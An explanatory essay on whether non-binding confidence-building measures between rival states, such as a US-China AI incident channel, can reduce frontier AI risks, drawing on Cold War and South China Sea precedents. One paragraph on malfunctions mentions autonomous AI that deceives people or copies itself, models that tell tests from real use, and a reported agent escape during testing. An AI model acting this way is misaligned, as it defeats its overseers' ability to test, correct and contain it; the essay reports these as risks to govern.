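# Can non-binding confidence-building measures between rival states constrain frontier AI risks?

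## What are confidence-building measures, and which AI risks would they have to reduce?

A confidence-building measure is a step that rival states agree on to make their military or technical behaviour more predictable, without settling their dispute or requiring either side to disarm. Two hostile armies might warn each other before large exercises or connect their headquarters by a direct telephone line. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out many of the best-known measures during the Cold War. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that this channel is best understood as a confidence-building measure. It has no enforcement or verification (checking by inspection or technical means that a rival's statement is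 true), and it would not slow either country's AI work.

Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* traces the practice, which is older than its name, to European armies that invited foreign observers to their exercises before the First World War. The modern version took shape after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war. It spread to the rest of Europe with the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration that 35 states signed in 1975. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki talks, the Helsinki measures responded to the worry that a large exercise could be cover for a surprise attack. An army that sees 50,000 enemy troops moving towards its border cannot easily tell training from invasion. If it mobilises to be safe, the other side sees a threat in turn. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which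 steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel threatened and respond in kind. Confidence-building measures are meant to interrupt that cycle with what Holst and Melander, quoted in Fisher's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, called "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats".

Confidence-building measures differ from arms control, which caps or reduces weapons. The Helsinki measures were meant to make military activity less secret. They did not limit any state's forces, as Darilek notes, and included no verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction for military AI and recommends transparency among the leading AI countries while agreed limits may be out of reach.

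Scholars disagree about how broadly to define confidence-building measures. Fisher contrasts Levite and Landau, who reserve the term for formal agreements that increase openness about security, with Cossa, who also counts informal and unilateral steps. Desjardins complained that specialists had begun to relabel all sorts of contact between governments as confidence-building. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lends this complaint some support by including joint sports events in its repository of military confidence-building measures. Such a broad definition makes it very hard to say what a measure was meant to change, let alone whether it did.

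### Five kinds of measure

Most of the measures that could matter for AI fall into five kinds. Notification means telling a rival in advance, or promptly afterwards, about an activity that might alarm it. The Helsinki signatories promised 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inform each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained nuclear detonation. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for an alert about a runaway AI system.

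A transparency measure gives a rival regular information, or access for observers, so that it can judge the other state's capabilities and intentions. For example, governments can report their arms imports and exports to the public UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991. A hotline is a standing communication link between named offices of two governments for use in a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963.

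Rules of conduct are agreed limits on how forces behave when they meet. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and aircraft made threatening passes, so the two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Among other things, the agreement bans simulated attacks and requires ships that shadow the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

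Joint exercises are drills that rivals carry out together, for instance to practise finding survivors of a shipping accident. An exercise that a state holds alone, or with its allies against a rival, can instead be meant to threaten. Darilek gives the example of the large manoeuvres that the Soviet Union staged near the Polish border in 1981 to intimidate reformers in Poland.

Rivals may agree on any of these measures directly or through a regional forum, a standing body where a region's states discuss security, such as the ASEAN Regional Forum in Asia.

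### What "non-binding" means

An agreement is non-binding if it creates no legal duty, so a state that breaks it faces only political consequences. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting a formal definition. The current draft, presented in Fife's *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), covers written agreements between states or international organisations that in themselves create no rights or obligations under international law.

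Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), US agencies must consider whether the parties meant to bind themselves in law or only to give their words "political or moral weight", whatever the document's title. The regulation cites the Helsinki Final Act as an example of a purely political text.

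The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* observes that non-binding texts may still create moral and political incentives to comply. Governments also care whether an agreement appears legally binding. In 2012 the navies of the western Pacific considered a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and only China rejected it. Le Mière (2014) reports that a deputy commander of the Chinese navy objected to the word "code" because it suggested a legally binding agreement. Two years later all 21 member navies, including China's, accepted the code, which the U.S. Pacific Command's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) described as not legally binding.

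Several well-known confidence-building measures, however, are legally binding. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* publishes the Incidents at Sea Agreement as part of the US government's treaty series, with a date of entry into force. According to Singh's *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, both countries ratified their 1996 agreement on confidence-building along their disputed border. The text in the Peace Agreements Database allows either country to withdraw on six months' notice. Neither agreement sets a penalty for breaking it.

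A measure's legal force also doesn't determine whether states can check compliance. The Stockholm Document of 1986, the successor to the Helsinki measures, was only "politically binding", according to the State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. Yet it gave states the right to inspect each other's military activities on site, and the host could not refuse. The naval agreement of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspections; officers from the two sides meet once a year to review it. The legal status of each measure therefore needs to be stated case by case, and the US-China AI channel's lack of legal force is not in itself a reason to expect it to fail. The lack of any way to check the information exchanged through it may be the bigger weakness.

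### Four risks between AI rivals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study with co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge, also includes agents built on these models. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The study sets no threshold for size or computing power because the capabilities of the leading models keep changing.

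*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and Chinese governments organise their AI talks along these lines. Misuse and malfunction threaten both rivals. The rivalry itself creates two more risks, that each side may skimp on safety to win a race and that AI may play a part in a military crisis. A confidence-building measure reduces any of these four risks only if it changes what at least one government does.

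The first risk is misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals who could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. How much these models raise the danger in practice is less certain. Inside Privacy's summary of the survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that anyone trying to produce a weapon still faces practical obstacles.

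To reduce this risk, a state would have to make its developers test and protect their models before release, even where the likely victims live abroad. It would also have to warn its rival of plots that threaten only the rival. Xiao sees this as the clearest opening for early cooperation, and suggests that the two governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The two states' interests overlap here, but less than the term "non-state" implies. Bengio and colleagues find state-associated groups among those who use AI in cyber operations, and a government is unlikely to report hackers it shelters.

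AI systems can cause harm without anyone intending it. These accidents range from an AI system writing faulty code to people losing control of a highly autonomous system, which may deceive them or copy itself. Failures are harder to stop when they involve AI agents, which act with more autonomy, so a person may step in too late. Testing also catches less than it did. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Xiao mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

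A state that wanted to reduce this risk would have to learn of serious failures inside its own companies, then tell its rival soon enough for the rival to look for the same fault. Most states are not ready even to learn of the failures. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Xiao describes the same problem as a gap between expertise and authority, since companies and universities hold most of the knowledge of frontier AI while governments manage crises. A hotline between governments is of little use if companies don't have to report failures to the officials who would use it.

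The AI race is a harder case. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that thinks this way will tend to see a month of safety testing as a month lost to its rival. To reduce the risk, it would have to voluntarily delay a release or a training run (the long computation that produces a model).

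Notification and transparency leave each side free to build what it likes, so their advocates expect them to reduce risk indirectly. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on the abilities of models their companies have not yet released. Each country could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous, and when both should hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds advance notice of major training runs, as one of several steps to keep rapid progress in one country from looking like preparation for an attack. Both papers present these steps as groundwork for a later agreement with verification, which suggests that even advocates do not expect transparency alone to stop a race.

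Military escalation is the AI risk closest to those the Cold War measures were meant to reduce. Armed forces can use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and support command decisions, and a mistake in any of these could look intentional. Xiao gives the examples of a false warning and an unintended cyber action, either of which the other side could take for a deliberate attack. A government with little time and little trust in its rival might retaliate against an accident. In a 2021 position paper cited by Lonergan, the Chinese government raised a similar concern that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". To lower this risk, a state whose system misfired would have to admit it within hours, even though this would reveal secrets and cause embarrassment. The other state would have to ask what had happened before retaliating, and believe the answer. Both would also have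 to keep people in charge of decisions to use force, which a rival cannot easily observe.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

A measure can succeed at three levels. Adoption means that the states set it up, compliance means that they followed it, and effect means that it made them act differently than they would have without it.

A border clash between India and China in June 2020 shows why compliance with a measure doesn't prove that it reduced the risk. Liu reports in *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting* that twenty Indian soldiers died in a brawl with sticks and rocks. Neither side fired a gun, and the 1996 agreement prohibits gunfire near the line between them. Both states had adopted the rule and, on firearms at least, complied with it. The rule may have kept the brawl from becoming a gun battle, but it is also possible that neither army wanted a war and both would have held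 their fire anyway.

Effect is the level that matters for AI, and it is the hardest to show, because calm relations make both confidence-building measures and good behaviour more likely. In an invented example, 100 calm pairs of rivals avoid a crisis 90% of the time and 100 tense pairs 50% of the time, with or without a hotline. If 80 of the calm pairs and 20 of the tense pairs have a hotline, 82 of the 100 pairs with one avoid a crisis (72 calm and 10 tense), compared with 58 of the 100 without (18 calm and 40 tense). Hotlines would appear to have prevented 24 crises, but the difference arises only because calm pairs are more likely to have them.

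The European record has this problem. Confidence-building prospered in the early 1970s, when East-West relations were improving, and again in the late 1980s under Gorbachev. Fisher concludes that nobody has clearly shown that the measures caused the transformation of those relations. The measures may have changed how each side saw the other, sped up a change already under way, or made little difference.

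Timing can also mislead when a measure follows a crisis. The 1963 hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, and almost any year would have looked calm by comparison. A measure can do harm too. Darilek recounts that critics of the Helsinki measures asked what would happen if a state announced an exercise, even invited observers, and used it as the prelude to an attack. In that case, the notice would have lowered the victim's guard.

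Evidence from periods of tension is stronger, because calm relations cannot explain good behaviour then. In 1985, after the détente of the 1970s had collapsed, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents between the American and Soviet navies were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He gave an impression rather than a count, and he had reason to speak well of an agreement that the Navy itself ran, but the improvement he described had outlasted the friendly years in which the two sides signed the agreement.

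## How can a promise that binds nobody change what a rival does?

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no world government can force states to keep their word. Even a legally binding treaty therefore depends on its members' willingness to keep it, so the lack of legal force is less of a disadvantage than it might seem. A non-binding measure can work if it changes what a rival believes, or what the rival stands to gain and lose. Over many years, it may also change what the rival's officials want.

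### The fear of holding back alone

Jervis illustrates the security dilemma with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to protect its trade, but any fleet strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary warned the king that it could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its navy against them, but that they often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

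The problem can be modeled partly on the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit instead.

Rival states can face the same choice. In the invented example below, each state either restrains itself, for instance by keeping its troops away from a border, or seeks an advantage. Higher numbers are better.

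| Payoff to a state | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival seeks an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| If it restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| If it seeks an advantage | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint brings 4p on average. Seeking an advantage brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good only if p is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 1/2 expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from seeking an advantage. Two such governments would both seek an advantage and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

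Confidence-building measures mainly raise p. They can also reduce the harm to a state that restrains itself when its rival does not. Suppose that advance notice of troop movements gives a state time to prepare, which raises its payoff for restraining itself alone from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worthwhile once p reaches 1/2, so the wary government can hold back. Jervis similarly argues that states that are hard to destroy in a surprise attack can wait to see what a rival does, while vulnerable states have to act at the first sign of a threat.

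The stag hunt doesn't fit every rivalry, because it assumes that both governments like joint restraint best and see it as an option. In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis cites, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain alone, Russia alone or both of them built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but left out the possibility that neither would. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as a frightened neighbour. Jervis thinks the British did this with Hitler, who they believed wanted only to correct limited grievances.

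### Signals that hostile states avoid

A government can't observe a rival's intentions, but it can learn about them from what the rival does. Suppose that in the example above half of all rivals are restrained states and half seek an advantage, and that 90% of the restrained states give notice before a large exercise but only 30% of the others do. Out of 100 rivals, 45 restrained states and 15 others send a notice. A government that receives one can put the chance that its rival is restrained at 45 out of 60, or 3/4. This is above the 2/3 it needs, so it holds back.

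If 90% of both groups sent notices, half of the senders would be restrained states. The government would still put the chance that a sender is restrained at 1/2, so the notice would change nothing. The notice would already stop working once more than 45% of the advantage-seeking states sent it.

A notice therefore reassures a rival only to the extent that a hostile state would be reluctant to send it. The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Political scientists call taking such a risk a costly signal. A peaceful state that sends one accepts little more than some added risk, while a hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival.

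The difficulty is choosing how much to risk. If a first step is trivial, hostile states will take it too, to fool the other side later. If it is too dangerous, even peaceful states will refuse. Kydd argues that a suitable level of risk between these extremes always exists, however deep the distrust, and that deeper distrust only means starting smaller. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, reply that the right conditions rarely, if ever, occur.

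Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Players in random pairs played two rounds for money. "Benign" players earned most if both sides cooperated, and "hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Each player knew their own type and the odds that the partner was benign, but not the partner's type. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second.

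Signals worked as Kydd predicted. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Cooperation was therefore better evidence of good intentions when it was riskier. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much weaker than in Kydd's theory. Even when each partner had a two-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs cooperated at most 54% of the time. When the chance was one in three, they failed to cooperate in 60 to 80% of cases, even at intermediate stakes.

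The players were students playing for about a dollar, and governments have more time and advice. But Yoder and Haynes had set conditions that favoured cooperation, so the result is still a reason not to expect one good signal to be enough. Initial distrust strongly affects even a perfectly rational government. In the worked example, a government that starts with p = 1/4 rises only to 1/2 after the same notice, and needs a second, equally informative notice to reach 3/4.

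Governments also have to persuade people at home. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun's *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals polarized opinion further. A gesture that satisfies doves at home may therefore do little to reassure hawks, whose objections are more likely to stop a measure.

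In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) show in a formal model that a state can reassure a rival simply by keeping up a cooperative public line, even when its promises require no sacrifice, which economists call "cheap talk". This works because a hostile state that keeps up the same line has to conceal its real policy, which is burdensome. If the model is right, non-binding promises should be more informative where secrets are hard to keep. A rival would then probably learn more from a promise about a programme that involves thousands of private employees than from one about a small military laboratory.

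### Notice as insurance against accidents

Even governments that expect the worst of each other usually want to avoid a war that neither chose. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises this concern about uncrewed ships and aircraft. Most armed forces have little experience operating them, and the report predicts new risks of accidents and inadvertent conflict. It also notes that even adversaries agreed on rules for managing encounters during earlier periods of military innovation and tension.

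Such cooperation can continue after much of the rest of a relationship has broken down. The United States and Russia still notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), although prospects for reviving arms control between them are poor. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, as do India and Pakistan.

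In *Confidence-building measures*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Ling (2012) asks what makes notification possible between states that distrust each other. Ling finds that two familiar explanations of cooperation fail. The first is harmony, in which each side wants to cooperate whatever the other does. This probably fails because states without conflicting interests would learn nothing they needed to know from a notice. The second is the threat of future retaliation in a repeated game. If the threat were strong enough, hostile and peaceful states would both send notices, so a notice would reveal little about the sender's intentions.

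In Ling's model, a rival can exploit a notice, for instance by sending ships to observe a missile test, but silence makes a dangerous misunderstanding more likely. If the gain from exploitation and the cost of accidents are in the right proportion, some states will send notices, and the notices will be informative.

Some invented numbers, separate from Ling's model, show how this can work. Suppose a state is about to test a missile. If it stays silent, there is a 1 in 500 chance that its rival mistakes the test for an attack, causing a loss of 5,000, or 10 on average. Giving notice reveals secrets worth only 4, so the state gives notice. A state preparing a real attack stays silent, because giving notice would lose it the element of surprise, worth perhaps 50. The rival can therefore relax a little when it receives a notice, and has good reason to worry when it detects an unannounced launch.

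If a misunderstanding would cause a loss of only 1,000, the average loss from silence falls to 2. Even a peaceful state would then keep quiet, so its rival could no longer treat silence as a sign of attack. The arrangement also breaks down if an attacker can use a false notice as cover, as critics of the Helsinki measures feared. That risk is smaller when the rival can check a notice against what it observes, such as the time and direction of a launch. The sender must also stand to suffer much of the harm from an accident, because a government whose mistake would mainly hurt its rival has much less reason to send a warning.

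### Repeated dealing

Some rivals would rather exploit each other than cooperate. To represent this, suppose the payoff for seeking an advantage alone is 5 instead of 3. Each state now does better by seeking an advantage whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the rival shows restraint and 2 instead of 0 if it doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 2 although both would prefer 4. Reassurance is useless here because a state that becomes certain of its rival's restraint will exploit that restraint.

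Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two states meet repeatedly, and each restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, after which both seek an advantage in every round. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one, and k the number of rounds until its rival finds out that it has cheated. A state that never cheats gets 4 in every round. A state that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 2 in every later round, a weighted average of 5(1 − d^k) + 2d^k per round. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if this average is no more than 4, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

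At d = 0.9, the rival must find the cheating within ten rounds, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 is about 0.31. A government that cares only half as much about the next round as about this one must expect discovery after a single round. A larger gain from cheating also shortens the time allowed for detection. If seeking an advantage alone were worth 10, the condition would become d^k ≥ 3/4, which allows only two rounds at d = 0.9.

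A state can still lose by breaking an agreement that has no penalty clause, because the victim can respond by ending its own restraint. Cheating is less attractive when it is discovered sooner, which is a reason to exchange data regularly even if each exchange reveals little. Jervis also recommends splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before risking more, and a single betrayal does limited damage.

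The calculation assumes that the relationship will continue. A leader about to leave office, or a government that believes it will soon have a decisive lead, may care little about later rounds. The calculation also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) find that conflict can arise when rivals observe each other's actions imperfectly. As a simple illustration, if there is a 5% chance in each round that one side wrongly believes the other has cheated, and neither side forgives, their cooperation has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten rounds. A channel for governments to ask each other what happened can help prevent such breakdowns.

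Rivals may also fail to start cooperating because each holds out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* attributes this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best possible deal. Jervis adds that a state visibly in need of an agreement invites its rival to demand more in return for keeping it.

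Trachtenberg (2025) raises a harsher objection in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable, which rules out meaningful arms control with them. If this is right, signals of goodwill from either government deserve little credit. But repeated dealing can work even with a rival that dislikes the status quo, as long as it prefers joint restraint to open competition and expects to be caught if it cheats.

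An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Fisher likewise argues that rivals can cooperate in limited ways while the sources of their conflict remain, as long as both find the existing situation uncomfortable enough to take small steps.

### Officials who keep meeting

The mechanisms above leave each state's goals unchanged, but a measure that brings officials together year after year might change those goals. Fisher reports that the European measures had this purpose as well as a military one. Their designers hoped that making the two blocs cooperate on minor military matters would create a "habit of trust".

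Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* distinguishes three ways institutions can influence the people who take part in them. In strategic calculation, officials follow a rule because they expect a reward or fear a cost. In role playing, they do what people in their position are supposed to do, without working out the benefits each time. In normative suasion, arguments convince them that the rule is right. Only normative suasion fully changes their minds, but role playing may be enough for a measure to survive when it brings a government no obvious benefit.

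Another article in War on the Rocks argues that states can't create norms of military behaviour just by declaring them, because norms grow out of a social context. Confidence-building measures can make such norms clearer and stronger. Non-binding political commitments may suit this process because they are more flexible than a formal treaty. Officials can try out a rule and adjust it without a new round of ratification.

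Socialisation has serious weaknesses as a restraint on a rival. The people who attend the meetings often do not decide whether to send ships or release a model, and they can lose relationships built over years when they are posted elsewhere. Scholars of persuasion also consider a group's size, its distance from politics and whether its members are new to the subject, and public talks between great powers tend to be too large and too political. Changes in officials' views are hard to detect, since an official who has learned to use cooperative language may still be acting strategically. Checkel studies European institutions whose members are mostly friendly states, so his findings are a limited guide to how enemies behave. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which includes states with rival claims in the South China Sea, is a much harder test.

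### Information that exposes a state

Many scholars of international relations expect openness to help prevent war. *Defense Transparency* (2011), from the University of California research institute IGCC, quotes Stephen Van Evera's claim that "Anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war." It also draws on James Fearon's argument that poor information can lead states into wars that leave both worse off than a bargain would have.

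The main counter-argument comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The paper argues that a state can easily prove it isn't building forbidden weapons by letting inspectors in, but that states often refuse because inspectors would see other things too. Inspecting a military base for banned missiles, for example, may also reveal how to attack the base.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring is good enough to catch cheating quickly but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If catching cheating quickly requires revealing more than that, the two states cannot reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no effect on the military balance, some deal would always be possible,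 however great the temptation to cheat.

The same problem can arise in the worked example. In its original version, a notice raised the receiver's belief in its rival's restraint to 3/4, which was enough to make holding back worthwhile. Now suppose the notice also shows the receiver where the sender is weak, which raises the receiver's payoff for seeking an advantage alone from 3 to 3.5. Holding back is now worthwhile only if that belief is at least 4/5. The notice still raises the receiver's trust in its rival, but the receiver expects 3.125 from seeking an advantage and only 3 from holding back, so a sender that foresees this will not send the notice.

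Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq as evidence for their argument. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but they argue that it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

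Between the two world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on German promises without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which governments could count with the help of spies. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Negotiators did agree to inspections when they came to see the risk of exposure as mild, as in the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

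According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for technologies that are small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian products, and for states with many secrets near the sites inspectors would visit. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments don't want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to control its military ones. Frontier AI is probably among the harder technologies to limit, since a bank and an army can use the same model. Openness about AI could also increase the risk, because in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) rivals who discover that they are close in capability drastically reduce safety to win.

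The argument applies most directly to agreements that limit weapons. A confidence-building measure has no cap to verify, so it can work with much less information, but it also gives less reassurance. Its designers have some choice about what to reveal. A missile launch notice can give the time and direction of flight, which helps prevent a false alarm, without describing the missile. Limiting what is revealed is harder when the fact that would reassure a rival is itself secret, as it may be when a state wants to prove that it lacks a dangerous capability.

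## Did the ASEAN Regional Forum and its declarations restrain anyone in the South China Sea?

For three decades, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has tried to calm disputes in the South China Sea with voluntary measures. China and Taiwan make the same claim to most of the sea, and the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei claim parts of it. Wilkinson (2018) notes in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Confidence-building in the South China Sea* that the sea supplies around 12% of the world's fish catch and that 21% of global trade crossed it in 2016.

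ASEAN has relied on two non-binding instruments. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which dates from 1994, brings the claimants together with outside powers such as the United States. The 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea is a set of promises between China and ASEAN's members.

### Three stages and 27 vetoes

The Forum's ministers first met in Bangkok in July 1994. In its 1995 Concept Paper for the Forum, ASEAN warned that any of the region's territorial disputes could "spark conflagration", but thought it unwise for a young forum to take on everything at once. It proposed that participants first build confidence, then develop preventive diplomacy, and eventually create mechanisms to resolve conflicts.

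ASEAN modelled the Forum on its own practices. Participants decide by consensus, without voting. The Forum would have no secretariat in the near future and would advance "at a pace comfortable to all participants". The Concept Paper argued that regular visits and consultation had reduced tensions among ASEAN's members without any explicit confidence-building measures. It attached two lists of measures, one for immediate use and one for later.

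The early measures were mild and voluntary. Governments could publish statements of their defence policy, exchange visits between their armed forces and invite observers to exercises. When they presented defence papers in January 1996, nobody was allowed to comment on them, though ministers relaxed this rule later that year. The measures eventually multiplied so much that the ASEAN Regional Forum's *The Development of a Recording System for Confidence Building Measures (CBMs)* (2002) proposed a better way to keep track of them. The paper also counted the range of measures among the Forum's key achievements, but this is a claim about adoption, and a long list can mean that each measure asked little of governments.

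When ministers adopted the plan in August 1995, the ASEAN Regional Forum (1995) renamed the third stage "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". According to *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015), China and similarly cautious participants had insisted on the change, which made the phrase meaningless. The second stage, preventive diplomacy, never properly began. *Diplomacy to Prevent What?* (2015) traces ASEAN's use of the term to a 1992 report by the UN Secretary-General, who meant action to keep disputes from arising, escalating or spreading. Like some other participants, China guarded its sovereignty, and it worried that outsiders would use such a mandate to intervene in disputes it wanted to settle one to one, or in matters it regarded as internal, above all Taiwan.

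Participants could not agree on what preventive diplomacy covered, so they kept returning to confidence-building. Ministers reaffirmed confidence-building as the Forum's foundation in 2001 and 2003. In 2013 the Forum was still drafting principles for preventive diplomacy, its second stage, under which it would act only by consensus and when invited (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2013).

Hassan (2021), in *The ASEAN Regional Forum*, criticizes the consensus rule, under which the Forum's 27 participants hold more vetoes than there are in the UN Security Council. Hassan also objects that the Forum has worked only on general measures that apply to everybody, whereas confidence-building measures are usually designed for a particular conflict, such as the one in the South China Sea. The Forum has never tried to moderate a dispute, and as tensions rose it was "neither seen nor heard". Hassan rejects some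 defenders' argument that ASEAN needs more experience before it leads such efforts, because it had gained plenty before the Forum existed by helping to end the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia.

Hassan does credit the Forum with helping to bridge Cold War rifts in the 1990s and with building links between security officials. *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order*, published by The Asan Forum, is less favourable and suggests that regional bodies have become tools of great-power competition.

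### The diplomats who changed

The best evidence that the Forum achieved something comes from a study of Chinese diplomats. *Social States* (Johnston, 2007) followed them in four arms control and security settings between 1980 and 2000, including the Forum. It examined whether newcomers copied how others behaved, sought approval and avoided embarrassment, or were persuaded. It concluded that taking part in these settings led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative and more self-constraining commitments.

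China's conduct in the Forum's early years fits that account. In 1994 it opposed letting officials hold working meetings between the annual ministerial meetings. In 1995 it let the Forum discuss the South China Sea, having long insisted on dealing with the other claimants one at a time. In 1996 it offered to co-chair a group on confidence-building measures with the Philippines. A few foreign ministry officers ran China's Forum policy, and they seem to have acquired a stake in it. A senior Canadian official reported that the Chinese delegates apparently omitted from their reports to Beijing any suggestion that the Forum might copy the European security conference. That body also dealt with human rights, and the comparison could have lost the Forum its support in China.

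A simpler explanation is that China learned the Forum could not impose anything on it, so taking part required little and improved its image. But China's diplomats grew more relaxed in the 1990s as the agenda became more sensitive, when a government acting only on calculation should have grown more wary. I would give this some weight, but the agenda never reached a point where cooperating would have meant giving up a reef or a patrol.

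Acharya's *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States* (2011) supports Johnston's work. Acharya describes states that act from self-interest and shared norms at the same time, and regards China's move away from exclusively bilateral diplomacy as irreversible. But Acharya also notes that China opposed raising the South China Sea dispute in the Forum, and calls further progress towards a code of conduct a key test of whether China had really absorbed the norm. Fifteen years later there is still no code, partly because of ASEAN's own divisions.

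The larger problem is that the diplomats who attended did not command China's ships or dredgers. At a Forum meeting in Beijing in 1997, foreign ministry diplomats kept a proposal they had earlier hinted they would drop, possibly because so many military officers were watching. Johnston's evidence also ends in 2000, two years before the Declaration and twelve years before the worst of the trouble began.

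### What the claimants promised in 2002

ASEAN first proposed rules for the sea in 1992, recommending the principles of its own friendship treaty as the basis for a code of conduct and inviting all parties concerned to sign up (ASEAN, 1992). Early in 1995, about seven months after the Forum's first meeting, China seized Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claimed, and built a small naval post on it. ASEAN voiced "serious concern" and asked unnamed parties to refrain from destabilising acts. At the Forum that August, ministers encouraged the claimants to recommit to the 1992 principles. China kept the reef, and there was no fighting over it.

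China and ASEAN went on to draft a binding code, but they could not reconcile their versions. According to Wilkinson, the Declaration was the compromise that ended the deadlock. The ten countries then in ASEAN signed it with China in Phnom Penh on 4 November 2002.

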